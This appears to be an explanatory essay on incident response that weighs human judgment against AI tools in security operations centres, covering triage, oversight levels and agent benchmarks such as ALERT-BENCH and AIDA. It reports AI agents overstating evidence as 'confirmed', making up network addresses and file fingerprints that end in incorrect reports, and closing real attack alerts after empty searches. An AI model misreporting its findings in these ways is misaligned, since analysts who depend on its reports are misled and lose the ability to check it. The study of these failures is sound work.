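# AI and Human Judgment in Cyber Incident Response: Triage, Forensics and Threat Hunting

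## How incident response works and where its written rules end

Cyber incident response is the work of finding out whether someone has broken into an organisation's computers, stopping them and repairing the damage. In larger organisations, this falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks. Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire one. The team almost never sees an attacker in action, so it has to work out who did what, and whether they had permission, from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce about what happens on them.

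The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised its guidance on how to organize incident response in April 2025. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) groups the response itself under the headings Detect, Respond and Recover. Three more headings cover preparation, and lessons from each incident feed back into all six. The 2012 edition described a closed cycle of phases, which suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually resolved within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

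NIST defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. Much of a SOC's work is deciding whether an event is an incident.

### One login, from record to report

In an invented example, a payroll clerk's account logs in at 02:40 from a country where the organisation has no staff. The login service writes a line of telemetry with the account name, time, network address, device and result. A copy goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects telemetry in one place, searches it and raises alerts. One of its detection rules matches any successful login from a country new to the account, soon after a run of wrong passwords. This login meets those conditions, so the SIEM raises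 an alert. An alert is a notice that a rule or model has matched some activity, so at this point nobody has established that an attack took place.

A SIEM can apply its rules only to the records it receives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), gives the example of an organisation that forwards records from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and logins. The SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

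The alert joins a queue, and a first-line analyst picks it up. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual four tiers. Junior analysts at tier 1 sort alerts, and tier 2 investigates the alerts they escalate. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed, and tier 4 manages the whole operation. Tier 1's sorting is called triage, and it ends when the analyst either closes the alert or escalates it.

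In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe learning the job by doing it in a university SOC whose first-line analysts are students. An analyst there claims an alert, reads its details, looks up the addresses and domains in outside reputation services, writes down the findings and decides whether to escalate it. For the payroll login, the analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling and whether the same address has tried other accounts. If it has tried forty, the analyst escalates the alert.

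A second-line analyst, who usually has access to more internal systems, then reconstructs what the account did after 02:40. Perhaps it opened the clerk's mailbox, set up a rule to forward invoices to an outside address and connected to a file server. Once the facts meet the organisation's criteria, someone declares an incident. Nelson and colleagues want teams to rank incidents by risk rather than order of arrival, and they consider that ranking one of the most critical decisions in the process. They also warn against searching only the machines that have already shown signs of the intruder, since the attack may continue indefinitely on others.

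Incident handlers then contain the attack, which means stopping it from spreading. They disable the clerk's account, end its open sessions and isolate the file server from the network. Who may take these actions depends on how much disruption they would cause. A handler can probably suspend one clerk's account, but shutting down a critical service may need a decision from the organisation's leadership, and Nelson and colleagues expect the written policy to state which roles may disconnect equipment. The team also has to decide when to act. Acting at once limits the damage, while waiting lets the team watch the intruder and learn how far the break-in goes, at the risk that it goes further.

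During recovery, administrators change passwords, check backups for tampering, restore files from them, and confirm with the systems' owners that everything works. The organisation notifies any customers, regulators or others it must inform by law or contract. The team then writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned.

Real incidents follow this order, but some stages take much longer than others. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, traces a break-in in November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. The intruder entered a database server at 03:42 through an account that had no password. This raised no alert; the first came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines. An analyst recognised the break-in at 07:11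 and cut the server off. The forensic copy of the server, which the team needed for a full examination, was not ready until 23 December, six weeks later.

### What rules and playbooks settle

Much of this work follows written instructions. Detection rules determine which records become alerts. A playbook is a written procedure for a known kind of incident. For a phishing email, the steps might include deleting every copy, blocking the sender and resetting the password of anyone who clicked. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms can run many playbooks automatically, quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a login within moments of an alert. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to get their SIEM working well before adopting a SOAR platform, because a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and cut off people doing their jobs.

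Nelson and colleagues concede that it is "impossible to have detailed procedures for every possible situation", and suggest writing them for the most common incidents and for emergencies. They also left detailed how-to instructions out of the 2025 edition because they judged that practice changes too often and varies too much between organisations for one fixed document. More procedures would close some of these gaps, but would not help where a rule covers the situation exactly and still does not settle what to do.

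Suppose ten servers install the same new service, a program that runs in the background and starts with the machine, between 02:10 and 02:25. A rule for new services on servers matches ten times. Following the playbook, the analyst checks the file against lists of known malware and finds no match. The account that installed it belongs to a real administrator, and the program is a remote-management tool that many companies use. This evidence fits an intruder with a stolen administrator password as well as it fits routine maintenance, which administrators often do at night because few people are working. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers often use a system's own legitimate tools, which makes them hard to detect.

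More searching through the telemetry of those ten servers may not help, because the same actions leave the same records whether or not anyone authorised them. Evidence of authorisation is in a change ticket, the form a team uses to request and schedule work on its systems. A playbook can include the step "find the ticket". If a ticket lists these servers, this program and this night, the analyst can close the alerts with some confidence. But the ticket may list nine servers or a different version of the program, or it may not exist because an administrator skipped the paperwork. Then somebody has to choose between phoning a colleague at half past two, isolating ten servers that may be healthy, and leaving them alone until morning.

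Missing documentation is common, even in security teams. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off alerts for scanning other machines, as intruders do when looking for a way in. Nobody could explain them immediately. Some belonged to scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC, or that SOC members had set up without documenting them. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a SOC member had installed.

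Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* that analysts follow written procedures and also weigh business context their tools lack. This does not by itself show that the work needs a human expert.

### Benign triggers and the base rate

A rule that detects new services is working correctly when it raises an alert about one installed during authorised maintenance. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, questioned 21 security practitioners about the poor quality of their alerts and concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers, alerts whose rule correctly matched legitimate activity. An engineer can repair a rule that matches the wrong thing, but someone has to know something about the organisation to dismiss a benign trigger.

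Yang and colleagues measured how common these are. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts, about 25,000 a day. Benign triggers made up 49%, including 2.7 million alerts from outside firms the centre had asked to test its defences. Failed attacks caused another 27%. The researchers could not determine the cause of 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks.

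That last figure is the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, before anyone has looked at them. It may not apply to other SOCs, because it covers only network alerts and comes from one research centre, where parts of the network are deliberately open to the world. The unexplained quarter could contain attacks that everyone missed. The 1,114 alerts also came from only three attacks, and the database break-in of November 2021 accounts for 1,101 of them.

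With a base rate this low, accuracy is a useless measure, because a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time. The table shows better measures, calculated from invented counts with the same base rate and one alert per attack.

| | Tool flags it | Tool closes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
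| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The missed-attack rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of real attacks that it wrongly closes as harmless, here 1 of 10, or 10%. It always equals 100% minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, here 9 of 1,009, or a little under 1%. The tool wrongly flags only one harmless alert in a hundred, but an analyst who opens everything it flags will still find about 110 false leads for every attack. Its closures are correct 98,990 times out of 98,991, even though it misses a tenth of the attacks.

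Recall also depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. Suppose a tool had flagged all 1,101 alerts from the database break-in and closed the 13 from the other two attacks. Its recall would be 98.8% by alert but only one in three by attack. Neither figure would include attacks that never raised an alert. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that four had produced no network alert that pointed to them. The SOC learned of those four from the account owners, or through other tools and people. A triage tool that reads only network alerts could not have caught them, however high its measured recall.

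### Three kinds of tool

Vendors use the word AI for quite different products, and one way to tell them apart is by who chooses the next step. In fixed automation, whoever wrote the rule or playbook chose it in advance. The supercomputing centre has a system of this kind, which blocks network addresses when their traffic matches high-confidence patterns. It handled 44.9% of the alerts in the period above, and nearly 14,000 a day remained. Anyone can read the rule to see why the system acted, but the rule can still be wrong about intent. By Yang and colleagues' counts, roughly two in five of the alerts the system handled were benign triggers.

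An assistant is a language model that answers questions. The analyst asks it to explain an unfamiliar command, summarise a long record or translate a question into the SIEM's search language. The analyst then decides what to do with the answer, so a wrong answer does harm only if the analyst acts on it.

An agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own searches or actions through tools. Banstola and colleagues built one for their university SOC and published the steps it took on a real alert, which they chose as an example of success. A detection signature had linked one of the university's connections to a server that controls a backdoor, a hidden way into an infected machine. The agent searched the network logs for the connection and looked up the domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. It then got the machine's internal address from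 a second log system, the device from the address-assignment records, and the owner's name from the user directory. It reported that the machine was likely compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. The researchers had put the SOC's usual workflow into the model's instructions, but the model chose each search based on what the last one returned.

The report called the domain a confirmed control server. On VirusTotal, 17 of 95 scanners had flagged the domain and none had flagged the address. Together with the original signature and the repeated connections, that is decent evidence, but "confirmed" overstates it. In this design, an analyst reviews the report before anything happens and can check such wording against the attached search results.

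### Where the person stands

A tool's type does not determine how much it may do alone. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the tool's decision before it takes effect. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a SOAR platform that prepares to isolate a critical server and waits for an analyst to confirm. With a human on the loop, the tool acts while a person watches and can reverse its actions, as when software removes phishing emails from mailboxes under an analyst's supervision. With the human out of the loop, the tool acts and people at most audit its decisions afterwards. Finer scales of autonomy exist and matter most for containment.

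People use these labels loosely. Mohsin and colleagues themselves put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of one level but describe analysts who supervise and step in only for exceptions, which is on the loop. A buyer can tell which arrangement a tool uses by asking what happens if nobody responds for an hour. A human is in the loop if the tool's decision waits for a response, and on the loop at best if the decision goes ahead and stands without one.

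On-the-loop oversight, in which an analyst watches a tool and can reverse what it does, is also more useful for some decisions than for others. If the tool wrongly isolates a computer, the person using that computer will soon complain, but if it wrongly closes an alert, the analyst has no particular reason to look at the decision.

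## The argument that tasks without rules need human experts

No rule settles what the analyst should do about ten servers at half past two. Many security professionals conclude that such decisions belong to human experts. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 of them, mostly senior managers, between November 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees went through their own tasks and said how much of each a tool might do alone. Where nobody could give the tool formal criteria for the right action, they wanted a person to decide. They wanted people to plan strategy, judge risks in light of their own company's business, and deal with customers or lawyers in a crisis. In a major incident, they wanted a tool to propose steps such as isolating machines and a person to approve them. They were more willing to let a tool act first when time was short and someone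 could undo the action, and they would hand over continuous monitoring entirely.

These interviews are now dated. For most daily tasks, the interviewees were imagining tools they did not yet use, and the study recorded what they would delegate but did not test whether people or tools decide better. The argument still appears in recent research. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists contextual judgement, accountability and the recognition of new threats among analysts' contributions. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical. However, a lack of evidence for autonomous tools does not show that people do better.

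The argument has three premises:

1. Some decisions in incident response have no rule that settles them.
2. A tool can decide well only where there is such a rule.
3. A human expert can decide well without one.

If all three are true, those decisions need human experts. But the argument holds only if "no rule" means the same thing throughout, and people use the phrase for at least four different situations.

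### Four meanings of "no rules"

Sometimes analysts follow a rule that nobody has written down. Someone who has closed hundreds of tickets may know that a certain alert appears whenever the finance team runs its month-end reports, and may never have mentioned it. Researchers call this unspoken know-how tacit knowledge. Albanese and colleagues hold that nobody becomes proficient in a SOC without it.

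In other cases the answer depends on a local fact that is missing from the logs. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) describes two cloud storage folders that have identical settings and that a scanner flags as open to the public. One holds images for a website, so the warning is noise. The other holds payment records, and is acceptable only because no public route reaches it and someone has formally accepted the remaining risk.

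People can also have the same facts and still lack an agreed right answer. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's draft verdicts with those that analysts filed on 108 tickets at a university SOC. On seven tickets, the agent labeled the activity malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. The researchers judged one of these a clear mistake by the agent, which mistook a malware sample cited in the alert's background notes for one found on the computer. They thought the other six could reasonably have been called malicious or benign. Five of those depended on how much a network address's clean reputation should count against a signature for malicious traffic. Without an agreed answer, nobody can score the agent or the analyst on those tickets.

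Finally, a decision may need someone with the authority to accept its consequences. Suppose a team knows that an intruder has reached the payroll server, and payday is tomorrow. Disconnecting the server delays everyone's wages, and leaving it connected risks the theft of everyone's bank details. By investigating further, the team may learn how likely each harm is, but somebody still has to decide on the organisation's behalf which one it should prefer.

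One incident can involve several of these. For the ten servers, one missing fact is whether a change ticket exists. If no ticket turns up, whoever decides to isolate the servers or leave them running until morning needs the authority to take that risk.

### Whether a tool needs a written rule

Fixed automation needs a rule because it does only what its author wrote down. A language model can work without one because it has learned from a vast amount of text and can weigh combinations of evidence that no playbook mentions. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, makes a case for threat hunts led by AI, although hunting has few written rules.

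Albanese and colleagues argue that analysts' tacit knowledge is a reason to use language models. They observe that analysts consider which systems the business depends on, who its users are, which regulations apply and sometimes the political situation, and that fixed rules can rarely capture how analysts combine these factors. The researchers therefore propose that a model work as an apprentice. Analysts would correct its answers, researchers sitting in the SOC would note what the corrections leave out, and the corrections and notes would both be used to train later versions.

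They have not yet tested the agent's learning from corrections. Their pilot ran ten real tickets through a version without this learning. It found relevant threat intelligence for eight. For the other two, it made up details such as network addresses and file fingerprints, looked them up, and produced incorrect reports.

People can also write down more of what they know than they expect. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses. Similarly,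 on a small scale, analysts at the university SOC wrote their own investigation routines into the agent's instructions.

The fact that a rule is unwritten is therefore a weak reason to keep a person in charge. A model may still apply the rule badly, so someone has to measure how well it does on each task.

### Whether experts decide well without one

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. In April 2025, each analyst had 30 minutes for six cases built from real alerts that the SOC had received some weeks earlier. Two cases were real threats and four were false alarms. The analysts had their usual SIEM and a database of the organisation's devices, but they could not use AI or talk to each other. They decided whether each alarm was true or false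 and wrote down why. Three reviewers then judged whether each explanation showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst.

The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, or 83%. Calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, they gave 19 right answers out of 24, wrongly dismissed the threat four times and left one answer blank. Security software had already blocked both threats, which may explain some of the dismissals.

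Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation. Eleven analysts rightly dismissed an alert about developers' network traffic, but only one explained that the traffic came from tests that a firewall rule expressly allowed. Another wrote that someone was downloading the Ubuntu operating system. In that SOC, such a download should count as a true alarm, so the analyst's explanation supported the opposite verdict. Some participants confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal.

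A poor explanation does not prove poor judgement. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the reason and phrased it badly, and the neonatal nurses were right before they could say why. But a colleague who takes over the case, or a manager who later asks why someone closed the alert, needs a reason they can check.

The analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the device database. Information that seems to be missing may therefore just not have been found in time. The best performers compared several fields of the log with the device database and looked for related activity. Neither years in IT nor confidence predicted good explanations.

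Twelve people at one SOC is a small sample, and it is a weak test of experts because none of them had been a SOC analyst for more than three years and four had done the job for less than six months. Some of the answer key is also disputable. One case, a Windows connectivity check, is scored as a false alarm, but according to a footnote it was a true alarm because that computer should never have made the connection. If the footnote is correct, the analysts got 54 verdicts right instead of 60. The reviewers also disagreed about the only correct explanation of the developer traffic, "developer test". A reviewer who relied on the written case description found it too vague, while the reviewer with access to the SOC's own context accepted it.

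Whether more experience would help depends on the kind of work. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied people in whom it succeeds, such as fire commanders. They agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a situation calls up a pattern from memory. It can be reliable only if the situation contains regular cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often work under these conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not, however many years they have spent at it. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is sound, because people feel sure of bad intuitions as well as good ones.

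Some SOC work meets both conditions. A scheduled vulnerability scan comes from the same machine every time, and anyone can confirm it in the device database. All 12 of Moosmann's analysts got that case right. Recognising a successful intruder is much harder to learn. At the supercomputing centre, an analyst who saw every successful attack behind the network alerts would have had three examples to learn from in over a year and a half.

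Analysts also get uneven feedback on their mistakes. One who escalates a harmless alert will probably hear about it from the second line, but one who closes an alert about a real attack may hear nothing for months, if ever, and can easily take the silence as confirmation. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked by examining their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

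Kahneman and Klein also expect most professionals to be expert at some of their tasks but not others. An analyst who excels at recognising phishing may have no special skill at judging whether an administrator's midnight login was legitimate, and may feel equally sure of both judgments. For the same reason, the reliability of forensic examiners needs testing.

None of this shows that a tool would do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with statistical formulas and similar mechanical methods. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of their advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different occasions. But such a formula needs a reliable measure of the right answer, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions,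 and attackers deliberately change their methods. A language model may also lack the formulas' consistency, since it can give different answers to the same question. Where nobody agrees on the right answer, neither an analyst nor a model can learn it from feedback or be shown to find it reliably.

### What people can do besides judge

The best reply is that good analysts do not have to rely on intuition. When they are unsure, they can ask a colleague or find the missing fact, and they can take responsibility for the outcome. Moosmann's experiment did not allow participants to consult colleagues, which 92% of them said they do when in doubt. A fairer test would compare the tool with a team that can consult other people.

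An agent can also fetch missing facts if it has access to the right records. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model without information about people's roles, teams, working hours and on-call duties. Its recall, the share of attacks it found, fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. When the model could instead look up events and context for itself, its recall rose from 30% to 47%, but the false alarms analysts had to check rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. With Gemini 4, a stronger model, the same change raised recall only from 37% to 41%, and false alarms rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

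Yavin and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, gave an agent a company's policies, audit reports and architecture document, together with a live database of its systems. The agent scored 0.83 out of 1 on 32 questions, such as whether a particular system complied with the policy that governed it. In 97% of 30 further cases, it noticed that an old finding no longer matched the live system. The questions were about how systems were set up, with no attack in progress, and language models graded the answers. The researchers did not test the agent without the documents, so the study doesn't show how much the documents helped. The researchers also left out tickets and conversations, where a team would probably record that somebody planned to install a program on ten servers at 02:10.

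Some facts are not in any record. At the university SOC, the agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one signature for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on a university network often set these up. The agent had no way to look this up, but an analyst could have told it in one sentence. Doing so would carry a risk, because an intruder can use a tunnel too, but analysts already run the same risk when they close such alerts out of habit. The study did not independently check whether they were right to close those 15.

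An agent could also ask people, for example by messaging the administrator whose account installed the new service. It would need the right contacts, permission to wake people up, and a way to verify that the reply came from the administrator and not from an intruder who had stolen the account. A human analyst who sends a chat message also has to verify the reply, but can often do so by phoning someone they know. In both cases, the missing fact comes from the administrator, who does not need to be a security expert.

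However, no amount of access would let an agent answer for the outcome. A manager whom Roch and colleagues interviewed wanted a human to decide whether a drastic step makes sense, since a human is ultimately responsible. Banstola and colleagues point out that an analyst must close the ticket and take responsibility for it, even if the AI supplied wrong information. An organisation can retrain or dismiss an employee who decides badly, and its customers and regulators can demand an explanation from its managers.

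This part of the reply is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the original argument's. The person entitled to delay the payroll may be a finance director who knows nothing about intrusions. That person can also decide in advance, for instance by approving a policy that lets a tool isolate laptops but not servers. Requiring a person's approval also doesn't make a decision more accurate. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) expected people to get so used to a language model working well that they "skip the review, because it's easier", which would leave the model making decisions for which a person is nominally responsible.

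## Triage: closing an alert or passing it on

Triage is probably the task people are most tempted to leave to a tool, because there are too many alerts to read, each decision looks minor, and nearly all the alerts are harmless. An agent that could close most of them correctly would give analysts time for the others, but if it closed one that came from a real attack, the intruder might carry on for months.

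### What an agent decides about one alert

A hypothetical company's web server receives a request for a page called "old-backup". No such page exists, so the server returns an error, and a detection rule for web errors raises an alert. The request could have come from a broken link or from directory enumeration, in which an attacker runs a program that requests thousands of likely page names to see which ones exist.

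The alert gives the time, the server, the page name and the network address the request came from. The agent has to choose which of these to search for. A search for the page name finds only this request, because the attacker's program tries each name once, but a search for the network address finds 4,000 requests in two minutes. The agent also has to choose how much time to cover, since a search that starts an hour too late will miss the burst.

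After each result, the agent chooses whether to search again. Every search takes time and costs money, and there is always another log to look at. When the agent stops, it either closes the alert or escalates it to a person.

A playbook could tell the agent to search for the network address, which would settle this alert. Other alerts may need different searches, such as one for the account after a suspicious login, or one for other computers that have installed a new program. Agents appeal to SOCs partly because nobody has to write down these steps for every kind of alert, so a fair test has to let the agent choose its own searches.

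### Why closing needs stronger evidence than escalating

A needless escalation takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrong closure may never be discovered. Suppose that a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless escalation, and that an alert has probability *p* of coming from an attack. If the harm from a needless escalation counts as 1, the expected harm is 1,000*p* from closing the alert and 1 − *p* from escalating it. Closing is therefore better only if *p* is below about 0.1%, so an agent that is 95% sure an alert is harmless should still escalate it. The ratio of 1,000 is invented. The real ratio is surely far above 1 for most organisations, but it falls when analysts are overloaded, because each needless escalation then also delays their work on real attacks.

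Closing an alert also requires different evidence from escalating it. A single record, such as one showing 4,000 requests in two minutes, can justify an escalation. To close an alert, the agent needs either a harmless explanation, such as a matching change ticket, or a search that found nothing but would have found signs of an attack if there had been one.

An empty search result is good evidence that an alert is harmless only if the search comes back empty much less often for attacks than for harmless alerts. For example, if 180 of 1,000 alerts come from attacks, a search might come back empty for half of the harmless alerts but only 5% of the attacks. That is 410 harmless alerts and 9 attacks, so an empty result lowers the chance of an attack from 18% to about 2%. A badly chosen search might come back empty for half of the harmless alerts and half of the attacks. That is 410 harmless alerts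 and 90 attacks, so the chance of an attack is still 18%.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test of these choices, in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026). They replayed four days of recorded telemetry, which included a staged attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time and had to close or escalate it. Before deciding, the agent could look up other alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and identify machines.

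The sample had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Directory enumeration caused 126 of these, and 94 came from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Another three came from a scan for running services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Most of the 1,022 harmless alerts were about successful mail logins, encrypted connections or generic network events.

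The researchers built five common designs around the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows how many attack alerts each design wrongly closed. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from the rates in the study.

| Design | How it reaches a decision | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
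| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best. Chain-of-Verification read and wrote more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts.

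The designs often missed different alerts, and for most of the missed attacks, at least one design using the same model and search tools reached the right answer. Only 26 attack alerts were missed by all five, so a team that escalated every alert that any design flagged would have missed 11.6% of attack alerts and sent people 143 harmless ones.

### Empty searches, self-review and effort

Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations to see where they went wrong. In 1,148 of them, the agent closed the alert after its searches returned nothing, and 211 of those closures (18.4%) were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so the agents would have been wrong about as often if they had closed alerts at random. As with the badly chosen search above, the empty results gave the agents almost no evidence about whether an alert was an attack.

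The agents nevertheless treated an empty result as a sign that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. This doesn't prove that the empty results caused the closures, since some alerts may be both hard to search for and hard to judge. But ReAct and Direct-Prompt made similar decisions on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records. ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated 85.

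This habit would be hard to notice in an ordinary SOC. The other 937 closures after empty searches were correct, and nearly all such closures would be correct where only one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack. The habit also doesn't explain every miss, since the agent had found at least one record in 391 of the 602 wrong closures.

Self-review made the decisions worse. Self-Refine reversed its decision on 95 alerts, correcting 16 wrong decisions and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions and reversed 132 right ones. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification mostly changed correct escalations to closures, which reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the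 ones it already had.

The agents also did not consistently search more before closing an alert than before escalating one. Depending on the design, they made between 14% fewer and 25% more searches before closing. In four of the five designs, they had found fewer records by the time they closed an alert. ReAct, for instance, averaged 0.92 searches that returned something before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Part of that gap may come from the alerts, because a routine mail login may have few related records to find. Still, none of the designs required the agent to do more before it closed an alert.

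### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a new procedure, AIDA, to prevent these failures. It divides the work between an ordinary program and three roles, each played by a separate call to a language model. All four work from a shared ledger, where they can add entries but not delete them.

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests a search.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs the search. It writes in the ledger whether the search found records, found nothing or failed to run.
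3. The Strategist continues for up to five searches. It then has to commit to a verdict, cite the entries that support it and state how confident it is.
4. The Adversary, a second model call, sees the alert, the evidence and the verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the verdict and for missing facts that could change it.
5. The Judge, a third model call, makes the decision. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to rule an attack out. If an important fact is missing, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

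One harmless alert concerned a user who had logged in to the mail server from inside the network. The Strategist found seven successful logins in three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that a script was using a stolen account. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger showed no failed logins and no outside address, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge agreed and closed the alert.

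On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts to people (18.4% of the total), of which only 12 were harmless. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before deciding about an attack alert. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents. Processing the nearly 14,000 alerts that the supercomputing centre's automatic system left over each day would cost roughly $1,500.

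The debate between the three roles contributes less to the results than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered a second round. In a separate run on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54 that came from the attack, as many as the full procedure did. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced the false alarms from five to one but increased the amount of text processed more than fivefold.

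Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore came from the Strategist, whose instructions address these failures. They tell it to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision, and to try other search terms and time windows when a search returns little. They also state that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless, and that signs of an attack tool in the alert itself are reason enough to escalate. The researchers don't report giving these instructions to any of the five earlier designs, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the ledger and the forced commitment. A team that already has an agent could try the instructions first, since they take almost no effort to add.

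AIDA's seven misses were also unevenly spread. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from directory enumeration and the WordPress scan, but only one of the other five, which are too few for a reliable rate. It missed all three alerts from the service scan and one of the two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. An analyst who received the 217 would know that someone was attacking the web server, but might not learn that the attacker had gained control of a machine. For three of the seven misses, the network also produced a harmless log line identical to the attack's apart from its time and process number, so only the surrounding events could have distinguished the two.

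### A rule that would have beaten every agent

The sample has a weakness that matters more than AIDA's remaining errors, because the rule that raised an alert almost always shows whether it was an attack. Two detection rules, one for a web server error and one for repeated errors from the same address, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could escalate every alert from these two rules, close the rest, and miss only five attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA missed seven and had 12 false alarms.

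Nobody could have written that instruction without seeing the answers. On a busy public website, broken links and search engines cause such errors all day, so the same instruction would send analysts more alerts than they could handle. The five earlier designs still should have done better, since they had the alert text and the search tools but closed at least 91 alerts from a noisy attack. The comparison between designs is also still valid, because all of them worked on the same alerts.

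But the sample hardly tests the judgement that makes triage difficult, which is telling an attack from a harmless trigger when both match the same rule. The rule for encrypted connections did match both, but only 3 of its 276 alerts were attacks. The missed-attack rate of 3.1% is therefore weak evidence of how AIDA would handle ten servers with a new service and no change ticket. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts remain ambiguous without knowing, for example, whether maintenance was approved or what a machine is for, and suggest giving the Executor tools to look this up.

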